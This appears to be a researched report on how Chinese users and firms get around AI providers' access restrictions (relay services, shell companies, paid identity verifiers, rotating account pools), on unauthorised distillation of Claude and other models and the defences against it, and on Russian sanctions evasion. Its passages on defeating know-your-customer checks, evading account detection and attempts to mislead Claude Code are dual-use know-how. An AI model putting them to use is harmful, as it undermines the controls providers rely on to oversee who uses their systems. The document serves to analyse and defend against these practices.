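A relay customer cannot directly check that the model named by the service wrote the answers they receive. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by searching for unofficial services in the published code of papers accepted at two research conferences in 2024, then looking for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four have since shut down.

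The researchers audited three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each, for 24 combinations of service and model. Their main method was fingerprinting. A program sends a fixed set of questions to many known models and converts each model's answers into a list of numbers. It then sends the same questions to the service and finds the known model whose numbers are closest to the service's.

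In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tested the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. A 3% rate would produce fewer than one false alarm, on average, among 24 honest combinations, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably not false alarms.

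Not all of the 11 mismatches look like cheating. In four, the closest match was stronger or newer than the advertised model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A relay may use whichever accounts it has available. In another two, a service's "GPT-5" matched an open model with only 9 billion parameters, yet it scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers tested solved only 3% of those problems, so a model that small almost certainly did not produce the scores. Either the services switched models between tests or the fingerprint identified the wrong one. The audit is therefore better evidence that customers got something different from the official service than of which model they got.

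The largest drop in quality was in a model that passed the identity test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of US medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but cut back its step-by-step reasoning to save money. The relays may have been buying from the same supplier, since their scores were so close.

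Customers can't easily protect themselves by paying more. Some services charged at least the official price, and one charged about seven times that for an older Gemini model. In a regression across the 24 combinations, price did not predict how much accuracy a service lost. The researchers say this refutes the idea that expensive services are more faithful, but a regression on so few data points could have missed a moderate effect. One service was clearly better than the others. Only four combinations raised no warning on any of the researchers' four types of test, and three of them came from that service.

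Substitution makes the discount smaller than it looks. Suppose a relay charges 15 cents for usage that officially costs $1, but answers half the requests with a model that costs a tenth as much. The customer then gets 55 cents' worth of usage for 15 cents, a discount of 73% instead of 85%. That is still a large discount, but customers who wanted the best model for a hard problem may not have received it, so dishonest relays unintentionally help enforce the restriction.

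### Contracts through Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon has all three parent companies on a list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list.

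The sales were lawful. The Pentagon's list limits what the department itself may buy but doesn't forbid American companies from selling to the listed firms. The United States also had no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese-owned companies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. The sales didn't break the suppliers' own rules either. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in countries where it can monitor them, and Google offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong to customers who accept its terms.

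OpenAI defended the policy by saying, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." There is also a practical argument for the policy, which is that a supplier can monitor customers it can identify. In June OpenAI had suspended users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of using its models' answers to train a competitor, and it reported them to the US government. If they had used a relay, OpenAI would have found it harder to identify them.

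Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, regardless of where they log in. His argument is stronger if the aim is to slow those companies down. Monitoring can catch a customer who copies answers on a large scale, but it is unlikely to flag engineers who use a model to write ordinary software faster, even though that also helps their employer compete. OpenAI's policy makes more sense if the aim is to prevent specific kinds of misuse.

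Resellers can also use shell companies to hide who the customer is. DT Next reports that some have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. Such a company may look like any other small firm with a local address. It probably costs more to set up than an individual account, but one contract can carry much more traffic.

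### Location, phone numbers and payment cards

AI companies try to exclude barred users through know-your-customer checks, which are meant to establish who a customer is and who owns it. The simplest check refuses requests from internet addresses in unsupported countries. It locates only the last server on the route, which may be far from the user. The check stops people who don't know how to hide their location or don't want to break a company's rules. It does much less against Chinese programmers who already use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through another country, and relays get around it entirely. Google conceded to the Financial Times that location limits do little against a determined user.

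Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that some of the users counted there were really in China. That is plausible, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology firms, so the figure doesn't show how many users were in China.

Location blocking also excludes many people with harmless purposes. Most of the researchers whose papers Zhang and colleagues traced worked at institutions in places where access is restricted, such as China. They used unofficial services for their research, and some may have published results about a model they never tested. A customer from a supported country may also lose access while travelling in China.

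Anthropic also requires a phone number and a foreign payment card with a matching billing address, and it refuses payments from Chinese banks. These checks stop someone in Chengdu who has no foreign number or card, but they don't establish where an account holder lives. Account suppliers have foreign numbers and cards in bulk, and a relay's customers never face the checks because they pay the operator in yuan. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports on a survey of 100 relay services, 40% of which also took cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies launched new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, could not confirm the reason.

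Phone and card checks are usually a small nuisance for legitimate users, although they presumably shut out some people in supported countries who have no international card. Strict checks at one company can also send users to another. OpenAI does not ask for the same proof of identity as Anthropic, and 최 reports that Chinese users find OpenAI's models easier to reach through a VPN.

### Majority ownership

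In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had continued to use its services through foreign subsidiaries, and Chinese law could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales in this way.

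The rule resembles the ultimate-parent test for chips, but it depends on a share of ownership, so a joint venture in which a Chinese company holds 49% would fall outside the stated threshold. The rule is easiest to apply to well-known groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names as companies it could affect. A salesperson who gets an order from Tencent's Singapore office has little need to investigate who owns it.

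Even so, large companies found ways around the rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Ant, a Chinese financial technology group, gave employees business accounts through its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they accessed through VPNs. Both practices broke Anthropic's terms, but reportedly not American or Chinese law. 최 notes that China forbids its companies from building consumer apps on models hosted abroad but allows them to use such models for internal research and development.

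These cases expose different weaknesses. The rule was presumably written for customers like Ant's Singapore entity, so the failure there was in enforcement. ByteDance's engineers signed up as individuals, so there was no corporate owner to check. Other Chinese companies bought access to Claude from Microsoft's cloud business through Singapore units, and engineers on the mainland then used it over the company network. In that arrangement, Microsoft deals with the buyer, but Anthropic has to detect the breach. Microsoft told the Financial Times that Anthropic monitors use and enforces its terms, with Microsoft's support.

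The rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Foreign employees of Chinese-owned companies also lose access, even if they work in a supported country on something with no security implications. When a company moves its use to personal accounts, as ByteDance did, Anthropic no longer has a business contract that identifies the employer.

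### Identity documents and live photographs

Since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users to show a government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie. This typically takes under five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The ID must be the physical original, and Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, mobile driving licences and student cards.

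If the check works, it confirms that a real person with a genuine document was in front of the camera. That makes it much harder to open accounts for people who don't exist, although Qian reports that AI tools can produce fake documents and faces that have fooled similar checks on other platforms. The check doesn't establish who will use the account later, so intermediaries have started paying real people to pass it.

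Cheng traced part of this trade to Indonesia, where Anthropic offers its service. Chinese resellers travelled there by motorcycle looking for recruits. One 24-year-old woman earned about $1 for opening an account and buying a subscription, which she put at 3% of her monthly income. A university student who recruited others said each job paid about $3, of which the recruit got 30,000 rupiah and she got 20,000. She estimated that she had recruited 20 people. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

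People in Indonesia had already been passing identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges, so the intermediaries did not have to build this network from nothing. One broker told Cheng that mostly the same people abroad now passed the checks for Claude accounts. On 8 November an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with the check from 16 online sellers, and a price-tracking site listed some of them from 65 yuan (about $10).

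At that price the check is a real obstacle to very large operations but a minor one to small resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic described a network of about 20,000 accounts. If every account in a network that size needed its own verified person, the checks would cost $200,000 at $10 each, which a large company could afford. But the network would also need 20,000 willing people, and finding them would take 1,000 recruiters as successful as the Indonesian student. Anthropic checks only some accounts, so the network would need fewer people in practice. For a relay that shares one account among 40 customers, a $10 check adds only 25 cents per customer, though the cost rises if Anthropic soon closes the account.

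One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the verification check, and offered no refund. A ban at that stage wastes the fee, and the person who verified the account may not be able to verify another. How often this happens is unclear, because neither Anthropic nor the sellers seem to have published figures on how long verified accounts last.

Legitimate users have to hand over sensitive data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that an outside company stores the documents and selfies for Anthropic and collects templates of users' faces, which count as biometric data. If this data is stolen, users can't change their faces as they would a password. People who have only a digital ID may be unable to pass the check. The Indonesian recruits, who are paid a dollar or two, run the risk that a stranger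 could use the accounts in their names for fraud or hacking.

### Accounts that work together

AI companies also look for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one operation. This can catch a reseller whose documents are in order, because it examines how people use the accounts as well as who opened them. Anthropic has used clues such as the time zone of a user's computer to find people in mainland China, and Team Cymru has given AI companies the internet addresses of the relays it found. Large pools of accounts are the easiest to detect because they leave the most traces, while a family that shares a subscription with a relative in Beijing will probably go unnoticed.

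According to Qian, relay operators replace accounts before Anthropic flags them and spread requests across their pool of accounts. Both tactics require buying more accounts to serve the same customers. Blocking the relays' internet addresses is less effective because an operator can rent another server. Blocking whole hosting networks would stop more relays but also cut off ordinary businesses that run software there.

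Detection is bound to catch some innocent users. Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to relays, and its detection system flags 90% of the relay accounts and 1% of the others. It would flag 18,000 relay accounts and 9,800 legitimate ones. Closing every flagged account would be harsh, because about 35% of them would be legitimate.

This is a good reason to use identity checks selectively, as Anthropic does. A legitimate customer who is flagged can usually clear this up in a few minutes, while a relay operator has to pay another person willing to take the check. Because the operator can still do that, Anthropic has to keep watching accounts after they pass. The company would also learn more from a second suspicious pattern than from rechecking the same passport.

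Persistent bans seem to change some users' behaviour, but those users may switch to another American model. The software founder who lost nearly 20 Claude accounts has added three accounts for Google's Gemini, after a version released in November 2026 solved a problem that Claude had not. He told Cheng that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead.

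## Training a rival model on a restricted model's answers

Some relay customers collect a model's answers in bulk to train another model, a practice called distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that trains on its answers the student. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation that the teacher's owner has not allowed. A company that distils a closed model without permission does not obtain the model's weights, but it can train its own model to have some of the same abilities.

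### From questions to a trained model

The developer chooses tasks that its own model does badly, such as finding a fault in a large program. It sends them to the teacher in thousands of variations and stores the answers. It usually checks the answers, for example by running the code or verifying a mathematical result, and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student on the rest.

During training, the student estimates a probability for every token that could come next at each point in a stored answer. If it gives probability p to the token the teacher produced, the penalty is −ln p, which is 2.3 at a probability of 10% and 0.7 at 50%. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. After enough examples, the student tends to handle similar questions the way the teacher did.

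The teacher's owner can train a student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the tokens it could have written, which contain more information than the text. An outsider usually sees only the text. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured the difference by implanting a hidden behaviour in a teacher and checking how strongly students picked it up. Training on text alone produced 77% of the effect of full distillation with Qwen models and 49% with Llama models, where the share ranged from about 26% to 61% across three runs. Students can clearly learn a good deal from text alone, although one implanted behaviour is a poor measure of how well general ability transfers.

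A teacher model can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a problem several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of from examples to copy. The student may become better than the teacher at tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

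Distillation mainly transfers the skills used in the tasks the developer chooses. It usually does not transfer the teacher's safeguards, because a developer that wants working answers has no reason to train on refusals, although it can add its own safeguards. The student also needs a capable base model, so its developer still has to train a large model first or start from one that someone else has published.

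An export control on weights does not affect this kind of training, because the restricted model's weights stay on its owner's servers. Even after the host closes the account, the rival developer can use the stored answers to train every model it builds. If it then publishes the trained model's weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, part of the restricted ability becomes available to everyone.

### How much a student gains

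Early experiments had limited success. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models were less accurate than ChatGPT, and on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the training closed little of the gap between them except on tasks well covered by the training examples.

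Results improved once teacher models began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model had solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, and the student solved 15, or 17 when made to reason for longer. The test was small, but the improvement is too large to be mostly luck. The Qwen model had probably learned the mathematics in its earlier training and learned from the examples to work through problems step by step.

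In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning as ways to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the one trained through large-scale reinforcement learning without those answers scored 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could collect as many full answers as it liked, so an outsider working through relays would probably do less well.

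Very small student models gain less from distillation. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used distillation to train a student with 0.6 billion parameters to summarise and label articles. The student's coverage of the articles' topics rose from 78.5% to 82.8%, against 96.8% for the teacher, so distillation closed about a quarter of the gap. A student trained by a reasoning model did far better than one trained by a model that didn't reason.

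Chinese researchers have published work of this kind. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to improve a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

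### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each presumably a request and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
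| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, producing the step-by-step explanations that student models seem to benefit from most.

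Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It described its evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the three developers and has long campaigned for chip controls.

CNN asked all three for comment, but its article included no reply from any of them (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and DeepSeek had not publicly answered those either. According to Lawfare, Google reported a smaller attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

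### What 16 million exchanges are worth

The 16 million Claude exchanges contain too little text to pretrain a leading model on their own. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. If the average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the exchanges total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token collection. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would make up only about 1%.

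For later stages of training, though, 16 million examples is a lot, about 1,500 times as many as the Shanghai researchers used and 16,000 times as many as in the s1 experiment. A developer could discard nine answers in ten and still have 1.6 million. Even the 150,000 exchanges linked to DeepSeek would be a substantial set if most were carefully chosen, and even a grade only a few tokens long can be useful.

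The answers would also have been cheap. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, or $72,000 through a relay that gave an 85% discount. Training a given model takes computation roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass through the answers would need about 0.2% of the computation used for pretraining. Collecting answers and training on them therefore takes comparatively few chips, and the teacher's owner supplies the chips that produce the answers. This weakens part of Anthropic's case, which was that distilling at scale requires advanced chips and that its findings therefore support chip controls. The argument still holds for pretraining the student and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem.

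### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique, but called these campaigns "the critical core" of the six companies' model development.

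The agencies listed which American models each company had used and for what. They said, for example, that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. If they meant what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission may be small. At the illustrative price above, the exchanges Anthropic linked to DeepSeek would have cost about $4,500, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies. The objection is stronger if they meant what American developers spent building the models that were distilled.

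Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, under its formal name and its nickname, and an OpenAI model whose weights anyone may download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to doubt some of the details.

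The advisory is also only partly independent of the companies' own accounts. It includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns. The agencies wrote only that Beijing was likely aware of them.

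A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The accusation about Kimi K3 dates from July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Chinese government rejected the claim and insisted that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model. Anthropic sold Fable for three days in June and again from 1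 July, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 later that month. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but is unlikely to have used them earlier.

### The main reason, or one of several

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations instead called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

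Settling the question would require training the same Chinese base model with and without answers from American models and comparing the results. The developers could do this, but none seems to have published such a test for a leading model. A large contribution is plausible, because the controlled studies show that distillation can produce big gains in reasoning quickly and cheaply, and Anthropic and the agencies say the Chinese companies were after reasoning and coding skills.

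The claim that distillation is the main reason for Chinese advances is harder to support. Distillation does not account for Kimi K3's design or pretraining. The volume of distillation also doesn't track success very well. Anthropic linked about a quarter as many exchanges to Moonshot as to MiniMax, yet Moonshot went on to build the best open-weight model. This fits the view that a developer's own skill matters a lot, but it is weak evidence because the counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own services up to February. Anthropic claimed only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

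If distillation is the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, blocking it should make the gap grow again. Kratsios made a similar prediction in April, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at stopping the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If engineering and data matter more, even a perfect block would slow Chinese developers only somewhat.

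### Hiding, altering and blocking answers

Because written-out reasoning is so useful to a student model, many developers of closed models show customers only a summary of it or none at all. A student can still learn from the final answers, and DeepSeek's prompts show that a model may reconstruct plausible reasoning on request. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking the steps for mistakes.

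Another approach is to leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, uses a small stand-in student model to predict which tokens would teach a student well, then steers the teacher towards other plausible tokens. The final answers can stay correct while the reasoning gets worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows an example with mixed languages and malformed fragments. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead used a second model to reword the reasoning, which reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%.

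A distiller who notices such changes can discard the altered answers or ask again. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changed only the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, which hindered students while preserving the teacher's performance. The largest student tested had 3 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to Kimi K3, which has more than 900 times as many and whose developer can afford to filter its data.

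The American agencies recommended altering answers for suspected distillers without telling them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a silent switch to a weaker model. Another option is to add random noise, which makes copying harder but can also make the answers less accurate. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knows about the changes will move to another account. But a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

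Anthropic had already run into this problem with Fable 5, which it launched in June with a hidden safeguard against suspected distillation. It apologised two days later. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that flagged requests from then on went visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The visible switch is fairer to honest users and makes it easier for distillers to tell that Anthropic has noticed them.

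Signs of distillation in traffic include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and hundreds of accounts sending the same narrow kind of request. Relays make distillation harder to detect by mixing it with ordinary customers' requests. In October 2026 Anthropic added a two-stage detection system and removed customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had made the model's reasoning easier to extract. It also tightened quotas, closed tens of thousands of accounts and charged for some malicious requests that returned nothing usable. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the volume of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1% (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

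Those are the best published results for a deployed defence, but they measure how much reasoning customers can extract, not how much the defence weakens a rival's next model. If the 0.1% applies to individual requests, the system could wrongly flag up to a million in every billion legitimate ones. Anthropic warned that some customers' software would need adjusting, particularly programs that shorten or rewrite long conversations while they are still under way. The company also lost revenue. It urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise switch to a less protected model.

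It is too early to see whether Anthropic's new defences have affected Chinese models. Moonshot came closer to the best closed models with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, but it had probably collected most of the training data before the defences took effect. Models that start training in 2027 will be a better test of whether Kratsios was right.

### What the law allows

Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms of service restrict it, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. Someone who opens accounts with false documents or stolen cards may still be breaking the law, whatever they do with the answers.

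Copyright may not protect a model's answers any better than it protects weights. Suing for copyright infringement would also be awkward for American AI companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Government policy encourages distillation for industrial uses but does not tell companies to distil American models. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have nevertheless asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins. At least some of them therefore seem to think the rules could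 change.

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is aimed at the practice. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November 2026, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

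## Sanctioned goods that travel through third countries

Distillation needs only an internet connection, but restricted chips, bearings and machine tools have to be physically delivered. The best-measured evasion of restrictions on such goods is Russia's trade since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western countries and their allies banned exports of goods that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports before the war, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). China, Turkey, India and the countries of Central Asia did not join the bans, so traders there could sell the banned goods to Russia without breaking local law.

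### From the factory to the Russian buyer

A restricted component usually passes through several firms on its way to a Russian factory. The maker sells it to a distributor with many customers, including a trading company in, for example, Hong Kong or Turkey. The trading company sells it to a Russian importer, which supplies the factory. The maker may know only the distributor. Experts told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that manufacturers don't have to know every customer who buys their products after the first sale.

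A component may also never enter the country where its maker is headquartered. The sanctioning governments list 50 types of battlefield goods that Russia most needs for its weapons, including integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*, from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, found that companies based in the sanctioning countries had produced almost half of the battlefield goods Russia imported between January and October 2023. These companies had also produced nearly all the foreign components found on the battlefield, mostly in factories abroad. A chip designed in California can go from a plant in Malaysia to a distributor in China and on to Moscow. US law may still cover it, but the chip doesn't appear in US customs data, and BIS may never learn of the sale.

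### Finding a detour in customs data

Customs officials give each shipment a code for the type of product, and most governments publish totals by code and country. If traders are rerouting sanctioned goods to Russia through one of its neighbours, exports of those goods to Russia should fall and exports to that neighbour should jump.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) looks for this pattern in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks. Exports to a country like Kyrgyzstan could jump because it is buying more of everything, so the paper compares exports before and after the sanctions, sanctioned products with other products, and these three countries with the rest of the world.

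Suppose exports to Kyrgyzstan rise by 80% for sanctioned products and 40% for other products, while exports of both to the rest of the world rise by 10%. Sanctioned exports to Kyrgyzstan have then risen by 29% relative to other exports there (1.8 ÷ 1.4). Neither general growth in Kyrgyz demand nor a worldwide rise in demand for the sanctioned products can explain the difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), puts the actual extra increase at roughly 25% to 45% for sanctioned industrial goods, luxury goods and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Before March 2022, exports of sanctioned and other products to the three countries had followed similar trends. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned products to Russia more than tripled relative to their exports of other products.

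About half of the additional EU and British exports never reached the three countries. A lorry from Germany to Kazakhstan can drive through Russia, and if the goods stay there, Germany records an export to Kazakhstan but Kazakhstan records no import. Until 2021 the two sets of records roughly matched. In 2022 and again in 2023, recorded exports exceeded recorded imports by more than $2 billion. The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and of industrial goods that June. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries then began to shrink, somewhat faster for dual-use goods.

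### How much trade came back, and how soon

New routes through the three countries appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. They replaced less than 10% of the lost direct exports to Russia, although Chupilkin and colleagues found that the routes replaced more than half for many individual products.

Russia also had much larger trading partners to turn to. Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records up to December 2023, which list both the country that shipped each item and the country that made it. When a country banned a product, Russia's imports of that product from that country fell by 55% on average, compared with imports that nobody had banned. But Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all countries fell by only 27%, so other suppliers and routes had made up for about half of the loss. Extra imports from friendly countries took only one or two months to appear.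 Most of these goods were made in other countries, and about two-thirds were made in the sanctioning countries themselves.

The remaining shortfall in imports was large enough to hurt Russian industry. Firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. These losses also suggest that the trade figures did not miss large shipments, because these firms should have done better if unrecorded imports had made up the shortfall.

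The estimates of 10% and one half are compatible, because the first covers only three small economies while the second includes China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counted products instead of money and found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. This count gives every product equal weight, regardless of its value.

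GAO put exports of the 50 priority goods to Russia at $12.2 billion in 2021, $7.3 billion in 2022 and $8.2 billion in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Russia was therefore importing a third less in 2023 than before the war, even though its arms factories needed more. The KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that imports had stayed more than 50% below their earlier value for an extended period. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, however, concluded that Russian imports of "sensitive items" had largely recovered within a year. CSIS may have counted different goods. GAO and the KSE Institute both used the official list, so their figures are better evidence for the goods on it.

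China now supplies at least three-quarters of Russia's priority imports, up from 25–30% before the war. Many of these are Chinese products rather than Western ones resold by Chinese traders. KSE Institute's *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) attributes about 67% of priority imports to producers based outside the sanctioning countries, up from 55% in 2023. The share made inside the sanctioning countries and shipped through a third country fell from 21% to 16%. Intermediaries may therefore matter most in the first years of a restriction, before other producers catch up.

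The change varied by product, though. By 2025 China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. For processors and some other integrated circuits, Hong Kong took over most of the lost Western trade, which suggests that Russia was still buying Western chips through traders there.

### What Russian buyers paid

*From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study, compared the prices of exports to Russia with those of exports to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for buyers of similar goods elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). The price for Russian buyers therefore rose about 72% relative to the price for other buyers (1.87 ÷ 1.09).

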